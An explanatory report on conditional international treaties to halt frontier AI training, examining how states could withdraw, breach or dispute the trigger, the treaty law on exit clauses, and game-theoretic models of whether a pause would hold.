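# Would states stay in an AI halt once it took effect? Withdrawal clauses, reneging and the cost of exit

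## What is a conditional AI halt, and how could a state get out of one?

A conditional AI halt is a proposed kind of treaty in which states promise to stop specified AI training, but only if an agreed warning sign, called the trigger, appears. Training is the computing process that produces an AI model, and for the most capable models it occupies large data centres for weeks or months. The trigger might be evidence that a model is close to loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct or stop it. The halt becomes binding at activation, when the responsible body declares that the trigger has occurred.

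Many supporters of a conditional halt fear artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive work. They also accept that few governments would stop AI development today. A conditional halt lets governments sign while the duty demands little of them and keep building AI until the condition is met. Once the halt activates, the duty becomes burdensome, and a government may then prefer to leave, suspend its duties or cheat. Reneging means any failure to honour the halt after activation, including all three of these.

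No treaty of this kind is in force as of December 2026, so no government has yet had to decide whether to stay in one. The evidence comes from draft texts, formal models of an AI pause and what states have done under other treaties.

### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

One proposal with this structure is the Conditional AI Safety Treaty of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit that informs the public about threats to human survival. Its director, Otto Barten, set out the idea in Time magazine in November 2024. He built on "if-then commitments", promises that take effect if tests find a red-line capability in an advanced model, which the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others had recommended in the journal *Science* that year. In a podcast interview, *The case for a conditional AI safety treaty, with Otto Barten* (2025), he said the proposal also draws on the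 policies under which companies such as Anthropic test their own models and promise restraint if the results come too near a serious threat. He argued that companies should not make that judgement themselves, because the people building a model hold shares in the firm and have little attention to spare for safety.

The fullest version is in a paper of March 2025. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed earlier proposals and then recommended provisions of their own. The parties would have to include the United States and China for the treaty to be effective. The mechanism runs as follows:

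- The treaty sets a compute threshold, an amount of calculation used in training. Crossing it stops nothing. It only picks out the models that need a closer look.
- AI Safety Institutes, the public bodies that several governments have set up to test advanced models, audit each model above the threshold at intervals during its development.
- If the institutes determine that a model poses an unacceptable risk, the states must ensure that its development pauses. The risk can be loss of control, another malfunction or malicious use.

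The authors leave the threshold to the institutes. The proposals they reviewed start regulating anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 floating-point operations, a ten-thousandfold range.

Barten and his co-authors have described the halt in different ways. In Time magazine, getting "too close" to loss of control stops "any potentially unsafe training" within the signatories' borders. In the 2025 paper, a finding about one model stops only that model. Governments would see these two versions very differently. A pause on a single American model would burden the United States but not China, whereas a general halt would stop everyone at once, and each government would have to believe that the others had stopped too.

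Who declares that the trigger has been met matters at least as much. Scholefield and colleagues give the decision to a network of national institutes, with no central agency above them. China had no official national institute when they wrote, though five Chinese institutions between them did similar work. They also report that an institute may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models from its own jurisdiction, in which case the other institutes would have to accept its results. So an American agency would probably decide whether an American model had met the trigger, and a Chinese body would do the same for a Chinese model. States would then carry out the pause, since they have ultimate responsibility for enforcement under the proposal.

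The standard of proof is also unsettled. Barten suggested in Time that a laboratory could go on developing general AI if it showed a regulator that the risk of loss of control was below, say, 0.002% a year, which he gave as the accepted level for nuclear reactors. The tests that Scholefield and colleagues describe are far from able to show this. They call the evaluation of AI models an immature science, in which rewording a prompt can change the results significantly, and they cite the UK institute's own statement that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Their provisions do not settle whether training continues while an institute cannot tell if a model poses an unacceptable risk, which seems a likely case. The institutes "should be convinced" that it does not, but the pause follows only if they determine that it does.

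### Where politics stands in December 2026

No binding halt exists. The first legally binding international treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's framework convention of 2024, concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. In the United States, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The United States and China have less in place, though the White House has taken steps towards a hotline between them for reporting AI incidents.

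Two proposals from November 2026 go further. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for legislation that would let government block a company's risky training runs as well as its model releases, a power that Parekh (2026), in *AI*, likened to a licence to train. A week earlier, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, urged states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

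Neither man proposed a treaty to halt training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. A government inside an activated halt would have the same worry.

### What the halt costs before and after activation

The treaty would place little burden on states before activation. Barten wrote in 2024 that all AI at that time was far below the level of loss of control, so the treaty would not restrict it. It would also not restrict narrow systems for single tasks such as climate modelling or finding new medicines. In the interview, he concluded that someone who doubts that AI will ever become so capable has no rational ground for refusing to sign, because on that view the halt will never begin.

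Under the 2025 version, however, developers above the threshold would face audits of their models, security and management from the start. Cloud companies would have to check who their customers are and report how much computing they use, and inspectors could visit sites. For most governments, this is a modest burden compared with a halt. The burden may be greater for a government with secret military projects, since Scholefield and colleagues would ideally have the treaty cover military models too.

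The costs are much higher after activation. Data centres built for training stand idle, unless the treaty lets their owners use them to run existing models. Companies lose the revenue they expected from the next model, and investors who had put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI by late 2024 wait longer for a return or never get one. States also fear that a rival has not really stopped.

In 2026, Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment (how well it behaves as people intend). Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quoted Amodei calling this "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company's lead is three months,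 six weeks is half of it. OpenAI also paused the training of its most capable models that September, according to Parekh. Companies do sometimes pause without a law requiring it, but they can resume whenever they choose.

The comparison with a treaty is loose, because Anthropic delayed its own training without a promise from its rivals to wait. In a halt that every party honours, the rivals wait too, so nobody has to lose a lead. A government therefore has little fear of falling behind if it trusts all the others, but a great deal if it suspects one of training in secret. Idle data centres and lost revenue cost it the same either way.

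Activation also gives governments a stronger reason to comply, since it comes with new evidence of danger. Barten expects the public and experts to grow more cautious as models become visibly more capable and dangerous. That may well happen, but a model that alarms the public would also show governments how much a rival could gain by continuing to develop AI.

### Six ways out

Scholefield and colleagues say nothing about withdrawal or suspension. Their provisions include no notice period (the time between announcing a withdrawal and being legally free of the treaty), no penalty for leaving and no procedure for settling a dispute over the trigger. They discuss rewards for joining, and consider trade and a share in the benefits of AI the most promising, but do not work out what a state would forfeit by leaving. These omissions may only reflect the fact that the paper is a list of recommendations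 rather than a finished treaty text. Negotiators could draw, for example, on the draft agreement of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American AI safety nonprofit, or on the extraordinary-events clause of several arms-control treaties. That clause lets a state leave if it decides that events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests.

With or without an exit clause, a state has at least six ways to escape a halt. The examples are hypothetical.

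- Formal withdrawal: a government notifies the other parties that it is leaving, waits out the notice period and restarts training the next day.
- Suspension: a government announces that it remains a party but will not perform its duties until a rival readmits inspectors.
- Open breach: a government launches a national training project during the halt and offers no legal justification.
- Secret breach: a government orders its companies to stop, then carries on training in a military data centre that it never declared.
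- Disputing the trigger: the institutes announce that a model is too close to loss of control, and a government replies that the tests were flawed and lets training continue.
- Blocking the body that declares the trigger: a government replaces the head of its own safety institute shortly before the institute is due to report on a dangerous model.

Blocking looks like the easiest of these under the 2025 proposal, because each government would control the institute that examines its own companies' models. If the institute never makes the finding, the halt never takes effect, and the state remains a party in good standing that has not reneged. Other governments might suspect that the state had blocked the finding, but they would have trouble naming a duty it had broken, except perhaps the duty to hold proper audits.

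A government that prefers to dispute whether the trigger has been met could often do so in good faith. Scholefield and colleagues report the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, since it may answer questions about biology and still be of no use to a novice who wants to build a weapon. A halt would therefore depend on a pass, which is weaker evidence than a fail. Righetti proposes designing tests that would persuade policymakers and the public beyond doubt, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could create a bioweapon. An equivalent test for loss of control is hard to imagine, because the most convincing demonstration would be the loss of control that the halt is meant to prevent.

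The governments most likely to raise such a dispute are the sceptics that Barten's argument would persuade to sign. A government that signs because it expects the trigger never to occur gives up very little by signing, and its signature doesn't show that it would accept a finding that the trigger had occurred. One of Barten's interviewers may be right, though, that a sceptical signatory, once surprised by events, would move more easily from criticism to compliance.

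A state's ability to breach the halt secretly depends on what the other parties can detect. Scholefield and colleagues rank four ways of checking compliance, from most to least feasible: customs and financial intelligence, remote sensing of data centres, inspections, and devices built into the chips. The easier methods mostly show where the chips are and how much power they draw. From outside, a data centre running permitted models may look much like one training a forbidden model, so the other parties would need the harder methods to see what the chips compute.

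Withdrawal and suspension raise a different problem, because a state may have a legal right to them. If the treaty had no exit clause, that right would have to come from the general law of treaties.

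## When does treaty law let a state leave?

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 (FCDO, 1980) sets out the general rules on leaving a treaty. China is a party to it. The United States signed but never ratified it, though American governments have accepted much of it as customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they regard them as binding.

Under Article 54, a state may leave a treaty as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. Under Article 56, a state may not leave a treaty that has no exit clause unless it can show that the parties intended to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. Even then, it must give at least twelve months' notice.

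Suppose governments adopted a halt treaty with no exit clause, in line with the provisions that Scholefield and colleagues recommended. A state that wanted to leave could argue that arms-control treaties nearly always allow withdrawal, so the parties must have assumed that right. The others would reply, more persuasively it seems, that negotiators who knew those treaties and still left the clause out did so on purpose. Even if that reply failed, the departing state would have to wait a year. On paper, then, a treaty with no exit clause would be harder to leave than one with the usual clause.

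Negotiators would probably still include a withdrawal clause. When the United States and the Soviet Union drafted the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in the 1960s, Soviet diplomats thought such a clause unnecessary because they believed a sovereign state can always leave a treaty. They also feared that a clause might suggest states had no other way out. The Americans insisted on one because they thought the Senate would not approve the treaty without it (Nielsen and Simpson, 2004, *The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History*). A president who submitted a halt treaty to the Senate would need the same two-thirds majority, and senators would probably ask how the country could leave.

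### The extraordinary-events clause

In the NPT, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Its exit clause, Article X.1, takes up only three sentences of UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the text that the UN's disarmament office publishes. Almost every phrase in it has a purpose:

- Each party has the right to withdraw "in exercising its national sovereignty". It needs no vote or permission from the others. Nielsen and Simpson read the clause as a compromise: these words recognise the unconditional right that the Soviet Union believed in, and conditions follow them.
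- A state may leave "if it decides" that the conditions hold. The clause names no court or other body to make that decision instead.
- There must have been "extraordinary events", which the treaty does not define. Mohamed Shaker, an Egyptian diplomat who wrote a detailed history of the negotiations, found that neither superpower thought it desirable to fix the boundaries in advance. American officials mostly spoke of a breach by another party, but Secretary of State Dean Rusk also mentioned the outbreak of war and the end of NATO.
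- The events must be "related to the subject matter of this Treaty", which is the spread of nuclear weapons. A quarrel over trade would not count. The link can be indirect, though. The end of NATO would not have given any new state the bomb, but West Germany and Italy would have lost the alliance that protected them.
- The events must "have jeopardized the supreme interests" of the country, so the danger has to be grave and already present. Brazil proposed looser wording, to cover circumstances that "may arise" and "may affect" a state's interests, and failed to get it.
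- The state must give three months' notice to all the other parties and to the UN Security Council, with a statement of the events that it "regards as" having jeopardised its interests.

Most of this wording comes from the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, in which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The British and Americans arrived in Moscow with a longer withdrawal clause. It listed specific grounds for leaving, such as a breach by another party or a nuclear explosion by a non-party that might endanger the departing state's security. It would also have let that state call a conference of all the parties to assess the situation, according to *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (2005) by Bunn and Timerbaev, who both helped negotiate the NPT.

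The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, wanted more general wording. He held that any country could leave a treaty that had become contrary to its supreme interests, and he did not want the text to hint at China, which tested its first bomb the following year. The negotiators compromised on "extraordinary events", which covered a Chinese test without mentioning China, and dropped the conference of the parties.

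For the NPT, the drafters kept this wording and added duties to notify the Security Council and to state the reasons for withdrawal. Shaker called these duties "an additional brake on hasty withdrawal". Other governments tried to change the draft and failed. Nigeria wanted states to be free to leave if a neighbour's refusal to join upset the regional balance of power. Burma wanted the nuclear powers' failure to disarm to count as a reason. Romania wanted to delete the statement of reasons, and Brazil objected to involving the Security Council, some of whose members might not be parties to the treaty. Egypt wanted to restrict withdrawal further, by making it depend on a breach of the treaty or on a third state's supplying nuclear weapons to another.

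Nielsen and Simpson conclude that the negotiators were thinking of states that would leave because someone else had broken the treaty or acted from outside it. The negotiators seem to have given little thought to a state that would leave without provocation, as a government would if it left an AI halt simply because the halt had become expensive.

### Who judges the reasons?

Lawyers disagree about whether the clause is self-judging, meaning that the departing state alone decides whether its reasons are good enough. Bunn and Timerbaev argue that it is not, because the duty to send the Security Council a statement of reasons implies that the Council and the other parties may judge those reasons. If the Council found that a withdrawal might threaten the peace, it could delay or prevent the exit, or set conditions for it. George Bunn and John Rhinelander made a similar case in *The Right to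 Withdraw from the NPT* (2005), which relies on the UN Charter as well as the treaty.

The American law professor Daniel Joyner reached the opposite conclusion when he considered whether Iran could lawfully leave the NPT in *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?* (2012). He relies on the phrases "if it decides" and "regards as", which both leave the judgement to the departing state. The only limit he accepts is the general duty to perform treaties in good faith, so the state's reasons must be sincere. Other governments and the Council may criticise those reasons but cannot overrule them.

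Joyner also agrees with the Japanese lawyer Masahiko Asada that a defective notice of withdrawal still takes effect. The state has broken a procedural duty and may owe reparation, but it has left the treaty. Asada compares this to self-defence under the UN Charter, which requires states that use force in self-defence to report it to the Security Council. States usually fail to do so, and he argues that their action is still self-defence.

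The negotiating history supports Joyner's view. Bunn and Timerbaev take Egypt's argument as a sign that delegations accepted a limited right to leave. But Egypt spoke in March 1966, well over a year before the identical drafts of August 1967, and the final text contains none of the limits Egypt asked for. The United States has also moved towards Joyner's view. At a 2005 NPT conference, it called withdrawal a "sovereign right", which Bunn and Timerbaev consider inconsistent with its position in the negotiations. In a 2007 working paper, it conceded that the treaty gives nobody the power to stop a withdrawal, even one made for frivolous reasons.

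Joyner's other evidence is weaker. He notes that no state challenged the legality of the American exit from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which had limited American and Soviet missile defences. Bunn and Timerbaev reply that the ABM Treaty was bilateral and gave the Security Council no role. They add that Russia probably got the 2002 treaty on nuclear weapons in return. A government negotiating for compensation has a reason not to raise legal objections.

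The Security Council's power to deal with threats to the peace comes from the UN Charter, so the Council would have it even if the NPT didn't mention it. Bunn and Timerbaev therefore show that the Council can respond to a withdrawal, but not that a withdrawal for poor reasons is void. Nielsen and Simpson argue that the Council may review and judge a state's grounds for leaving but may not block its exit, which seems about right. Such a review would be little help with an AI halt, because the United States and China are permanent members and either could veto a resolution against its own withdrawal.

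### How exit clauses differ

Negotiators have reused the extraordinary-events clause for decades, with different notice periods. The ABM Treaty required six months' notice, according to the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's *Treaty ... on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972). The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days. Its exit article, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Duration and Withdrawal*, also requires a state that leaves to keep fulfilling its other duties under international law, particularly those under the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical weapons in war.

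Some treaties let a state leave without giving a reason. A party to the Outer Space Treaty can withdraw with a year's notice (NTI, 1967). *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a survey of possible models for an AI agreement, describes similar terms for the Paris Agreement on climate change. The survey gives the NPT's notice period as six months, but the treaty itself sets it at three.

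| Treaty | Ground for leaving | Notice | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT (1968) | Extraordinary events | 3 months | Statement of reasons to the parties and the Security Council |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Extraordinary events | 3 months | Same as the NPT |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Extraordinary events | 90 days | As the NPT; other duties under international law continue |
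| ABM Treaty (1972, ended 2002) | Extraordinary events | 6 months | Statement of reasons to the other party |
| Outer Space Treaty (1967) | None needed | 1 year | No notice in the treaty's first year |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | None needed | 1 year | No notice in the agreement's first three years |
| Nuclear ban treaty (2017) | Extraordinary events | 12 months | No exit while the state is in an armed conflict |
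| Landmine treaty (1997) | Any, with a full explanation | 6 months | No exit while the state is in an armed conflict |

The nuclear ban and landmine treaties block exit in wartime, when a government is most likely to want the weapons. Under the nuclear ban treaty's text in the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) database, a state that is in an armed conflict when its twelve-month notice period ends remains bound until it is no longer in one. A halt treaty could similarly bar states from leaving while the halt lasts. However, the United States, China and Russia have joined neither of the existing treaties, so these rules are no evidence that the leading AI powers would accept one.

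### Breach and changed circumstances

A state with no usable exit clause might turn to two other grounds in the Vienna Convention. The first, in Article 60, is material breach, which means unlawfully repudiating the treaty or violating a provision essential to its purpose. Secret training during a halt would clearly qualify.

The remedy for a breach depends on the number of parties. If the treaty were between the United States and China alone, the injured side could terminate it. In a treaty with more parties, termination would require the agreement of every party except the one in breach. A single state cannot end the treaty or withdraw from it because of the breach. It may only suspend its own duties, and it must show that the breach either specially affected it or radically changed every party's position. Secret training by a major power would probably pass both tests.

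Article 62 deals with a fundamental change of circumstances. A state can use it to leave only if all of these are true:

- The parties did not foresee the change.
- The earlier circumstances were an essential basis of their consent to the treaty.
- The change radically transforms the extent of the duties that they have yet to perform.

A state also cannot rely on a change that resulted from its own breach. The Energy Charter's *Sunset Clause (Article 47 of the ECT) in relation to Article 62* describes the rule on changed circumstances as well-established customary law, but says states may invoke it only in exceptional circumstances, as the International Court of Justice has held.

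Finke thinks a state outside the agreement is likely to gain a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the signatories, and that this could meet these conditions. It seems doubtful that it would, because the danger that outsiders will catch up is one of the first objections people raise to any AI pause. Finke recommends an exit clause largely because of this danger, and negotiators who had written a clause for it could hardly call it unforeseen.

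Activation is an even weaker ground for leaving, because the treaty itself describes it. Activation transforms the parties' duties, but in exactly the way they agreed. The International Court of Justice took a strict view on this point in 1997, in a case about Hungary's attempt to leave a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia for building dams on the Danube. Hungary argued, among other things, that environmental knowledge had advanced. The Court answered that such advances were not completely unforeseen and that the treaty had provisions for taking them into account. A conditional halt provides for new knowledge even more clearly, since its main duty begins when testers learn that a model is dangerous.

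Leaving under Article 60 or 62 would also be slow. A state must notify the other parties, explain its reasons and normally wait at least three months. If anyone objects, the parties must seek a peaceful settlement. If they haven't reached one after twelve months, any of them can start a conciliation procedure, which ends in a non-binding report.

Under Article 70, unless the treaty provides otherwise, a state that lawfully withdraws has no further duty to perform the treaty from the date its withdrawal takes effect, but rights and obligations that arose earlier remain. A state that trained a model in secret during its notice period would therefore still be responsible for that breach after leaving, though it could lawfully begin a new training run once its withdrawal took effect.

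### Could a state cite the halt itself as its reason?

An extraordinary-events clause does not require the events to be unforeseen. In 1963 American negotiators wanted a way out of the test ban partly because they thought China might soon begin testing. In April 2000 Russia's parliament explicitly named such an event in advance when it approved START II, a treaty to cut American and Russian nuclear warheads. Russian Life's *U.S. Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty* (2000) quotes the ratification law, which listed an American exit from the ABM Treaty as an extraordinary event that would entitle Russia to leave START II. A legislature ratifying an AI treaty could likewise list the developments that would free the country to leave.

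Suppose a halt treaty contained the NPT's clause, and the safety institutes activated the halt by announcing that a model was too close to loss of control. A government that wanted to leave could cite the activation, which would obviously relate to the treaty's subject matter and which most people would call extraordinary. The government would decide for itself whether idle data centres and a delay to its military AI had jeopardised its supreme interests.

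Other governments would object that a state acts in bad faith if it promises to stop training when the trigger is met and then treats the duty to stop as an emergency. They might well be right, even on Joyner's permissive reading of the clause. A competent foreign ministry would therefore cite the evidence behind the activation instead of the duty to stop. It would argue that a dangerous model exists, that rivals now know such a model is possible, and that the country needs advanced AI of its own for defence. The institutes' own finding would support the first claim. More alarming evidence for the halt would also be easier to present as a threat to supreme interests.

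The United States did something similar when it left the ABM Treaty. President Bush publicly objected to the treaty's own restrictions, which he said hindered the development of defences against terrorists and "rogue states". The diplomatic note to Russia, which appears in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, relied more on what others had done. It cited, without naming them, "state and non-state entities" that had acquired or were seeking weapons of mass destruction, and states that were developing long-range missiles. Joyner observes that the stated reasons described broad changes in world politics since 1972 and did not identify any specific extraordinary event.

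A rival's progress would be a more respectable reason to withdraw than activation. Finke considers a non-signatory that starts well behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and begins to build the facilities. Finke recommends an extraordinary-events clause with four months' notice for this case, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months and the signatories would need time to stay ahead. If there were no such non-signatory, Finke would leave the clause out. But once it is in the treaty, any party can use it, including one that only wants its own data centres running again. The other parties would find it hard to disprove a claim that a rival was training in secret.

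The notice period would delay a state's exit, but the state could choose when to give notice. Under terms like the NPT's, a state that gave notice on the day the halt was activated would have to stop training for three months. If it saw the trigger coming, it could give notice earlier and be out of the treaty before the halt began, or soon afterwards. Article 68 of the Vienna Convention would also let it revoke the notice at any time before the withdrawal took effect, so giving notice early would not commit it to leaving.

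## Why would a state want to leave just when the halt begins?

Treaty law leaves so much to the departing government that a state will probably stay or leave according to its interests. Leaving before the halt takes effect gains a state almost nothing, but leaving afterwards would let it resume training while its rivals are supposed to have stopped.

### The basic calculation

A government has reason to stay in the halt if:

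K + q × L ≥ G

- G is the gain from racing, meaning everything the government expects to win by resuming training.
- L is the loss it would suffer in a catastrophe such as loss of control.
- q is the added risk, the amount by which its own exit raises the probability of that catastrophe.
- K is the exit cost, everything the state loses by leaving that it would have kept by staying. This could include trade, shared access to AI and its reputation as a reliable partner.

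No government could measure these quantities precisely, but invented numbers show how they interact. Suppose G is 100 and L is 1,000. In the last row of the table, the government expects its rival to leave.

| What the government expects | Gain from leaving | Added risk | Expected loss from added risk | Exit cost needed to keep it in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival stays | 100 | 2% | 20 | 80 |
| Rival stays | 100 | 8% | 80 | 20 |
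| Rival stays | 100 | 10% | 100 | 0 |
| Rival leaves | 150 | 3% | 30 | 120 |

A government that estimates the added risk at 10% would stay in the halt even without a penalty for leaving. If it estimates the risk at 2%, it would leave unless it faced a penalty of 80.

If a government expects its rival to leave, staying forfeits a further 50, because the government would fall behind while the rival races ahead. Leaving would also add less danger, since loss of control would harm everyone and the rival's training would already create most of that risk. So a government that would have stayed without any penalty might now need an exit cost of 120 to keep it in the halt, even though it fears a catastrophe as much as before.

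### How bad must a catastrophe look?

Critics of a moratorium often argue that each state does better by racing, even if all of them would prefer a mutual pause. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, dispute this with a game between two states. Each state chooses once, either to race towards ASI or to pause. The pause is temporary, and a state that pauses may still reach ASI first, but safely. The choice depends on four variables:

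- The capability gap (Δ) is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and wealth. At zero the two states are equal.
- The winner's advantage (W) runs from 0 to 1. At 1 the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled ASI (C) uses the value of a safe victory as its unit. If C is 3, a catastrophe is three times as bad as victory is good.
- Technological uncertainty (σ) reflects how little anyone knows about what it takes to build ASI. When it is high, a lead counts for less.

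Each choice also has a safety level, s. A pause has s = 1, and a race has s = 0.85, which means a 15% chance of catastrophe if the racing state wins. The 15% is based on surveys of AI researchers, whose answers vary widely.

Depending on the variables, the two states end up in one of four "strategic worlds":

- Safe Harmony: both states fear a catastrophe enough to pause.
- Preemption: both states race, because each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe.
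- Trust: both would prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race, but each will race if it expects the other to.
- Subversion: the leader pauses, and the laggard races to overtake it.

The boundaries between these worlds come from two thresholds. The cooperation threshold is the lowest value of C at which a state prefers to pause, given that its rival pauses:

C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × P − 1

Here P is the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. B equals (1 − s)/σ and represents the speed that a state gains by taking fewer precautions than its rival. For two equal states in a winner-takes-all contest with low uncertainty (W = 1 and σ = 0.1), P is 0.5 and B is 1.5. The threshold is then:

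C ≥ 6.67 × 0.777 × 0.5 − 1 = 1.59

Each state will stay in a mutual pause if it thinks a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. Anyone who takes human extinction seriously would put the ratio far higher.

The second threshold applies when the rival races. With the same values, a state pauses alone only if C is at least 8.86. This threshold is much higher than the first because, as in the invented example, joining a race adds less risk than starting one. A state that breaks a mutual pause raises the risk of catastrophe from zero to about 12%. If its rival is already racing, joining in raises the risk only from 12% to 15%, while its own chance of winning rises from 18% to 50%. When C is between 1.59 and 8.86, the two states are in the Trust world, where a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable.

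A capability gap makes the laggard more likely to leave than the leader. If Δ is 0.2, the leader would win 88% of the time when both states make the same choice. The leader will pause even against a racing rival once C reaches 1.35. The laggard will not pause until C reaches 3.56, because racing while the leader pauses would raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. So if both governments put C at 2, the leader stays in the halt and the laggard leaves, even though they agree about the danger.

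Roussel and colleagues show that self-interest does not always favour racing. Their game is less informative about whether a halt would last, because it has no treaty, exit cost or inspections, and neither state can change its mind later. They also treat each state as a single actor, though they acknowledge that a governing party facing an election may give more weight to the next few years.

### Why a pause becomes harder to keep

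A real halt might last for years, and governments could reconsider at any point. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan modelled how their incentives would change over that time. The model starts with a leading state whose AI has just become able to automate machine-learning engineering. At full speed, the leader would need 18 more months to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower is six months behind. Both agree to stop advancing for 36 months but continue their safety research.

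The argument runs as follows:

1. If the follower cheated at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up with the stationary leader. This is longer than its six-month lag because 81% of its initial progress comes from diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader, which fades as the gap closes.
2. Both states keep adding computing power during the pause. It doubles every six months, and their capacity for research doubles every year.
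3. A secret programme that begins later in the pause has the same distance to cover but more computing power. The catch-up time falls to 8.61 months by month 12 and 5.74 months by month 24, although the visible gap between the two states has not changed.
4. The leader's response window, the time it has to react before a breakout succeeds, shrinks with the catch-up time. Monitoring has to work faster, which costs more.
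5. Eventually the necessary monitoring costs more than the states gain from the agreement, and they stop paying for it.

To put a date on this, Gan has to assume what each outcome is worth. Survival is worth 1 to a state, and full strategic control is worth 4, split equally if both states pause or both advance. The probability of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a state's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

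| Outcome for a state | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It advances and the rival does not respond | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

A state that cheats successfully gets 3.2, compared with 2.5 for complying. If the rival finds out in time, it restarts its own programme and the cheater gets only 1.0. A 32% chance of timely detection is enough to make cheating no better than compliance on average. This is a modest standard, since a cheater would still succeed 68% of the time.

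A mutual pause is worth 1.5 more to each state than a race, so no state will spend more than that on monitoring. At the cost Gan assumes, that is enough to deter cheating only while the response window is at least 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. By month 24, monitoring would cost so much that the pause would be worth only 0.70 to each state, less than the 1.0 from a race.

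The date moves a great deal when the assumptions change:

| Assumption | When states can sustain the pause |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Until month 18.9 |
| Both states do the same safety research and verify it | Until month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Until month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | Until month 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | Until month 10.9 |
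| The follower matches the leader's computing power and needs no diffusion | Never |

Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause safer and therefore more valuable. With cheaper monitoring, the pause effectively lasts to its end. After month 31.8, a cheating follower could not catch up before the leader is due to restart.

None of these dates is a forecast. Gan says no evidence guides the values of survival and control, and several other figures come from a scenario. The 6.89-month window also assumes that a state loses its strategic position once its rival overtakes it. Yet in the same calibration, a leader that waited out the full pause while the follower cheated would still be the first to build AI better than all human experts, in month 39.6. The decline in the response window is a more robust result, because it follows from growing computing power and a frozen frontier and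 appears in every variant that had a window to begin with.

In the baseline, a state is easiest to keep in the halt on the day it takes effect, because the response window is longest then. Gan's model also suggests that few states would be tempted to withdraw openly that day. A state that announces its exit warns its rival, and if the rival restarts, both get a payoff of 1.0 instead of 2.5. A government would leave openly only if it expected the rival to leave anyway or believed the rival could not respond in time. Secret training is a greater danger at the start than open withdrawal.

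This changes if the danger is as great as in the scenario that supplied Gan's figures, where a race from the start of the pause carries an 80% risk of catastrophe. The leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a rival's cheating by racing, so its threat to restart is not credible and no amount of monitoring deters the follower. The threat becomes credible after 6.1 months, when safety research has made a race more survivable, and the states can sustain the agreement only from then until month 10.4. If a race carries a 28% risk, the threat is credible at once, but the pause brings so little benefit that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1. A halt that relied on the threat of a renewed race might therefore fail if its members feared a race too much to carry out the threat, or if they saw too little danger to keep pausing.

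### Plan A and the growing stock of computing power

Gan offers the model as a test for Plan A, which the AI Futures Project, an American research nonprofit, published in July 2026. The plan is written as a story, set between 2027 and 2040, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence by a decade. The project's *AI 2040* presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

In the story, the two governments reach a deal in 2029 and stop all new training runs while they install equipment to check each other's data centres. Research resumes in 2030 with its methods open to inspection. They pause again in 2035, when AI matches the best human experts in every field, and resume the advance towards superintelligence in 2040. Unlike a conditional halt, Plan A stops training soon after the governments agree, but its parties would face the same choice between staying and leaving.

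The authors expect each side to cheat if it can, so their main safeguard is to account for nearly all the world's AI chips. By the end of the first year in the story, each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI computing power (Hamamoto, *What Is AI 2040?*, 2026). The writer Scott Alexander, who contributed to the plan, puts the figure at 1.5% in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) and reports the team's calculation that a secret project with that share would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The authors also arrange the data centres so that each side could destroy the other's if the deal collapsed.

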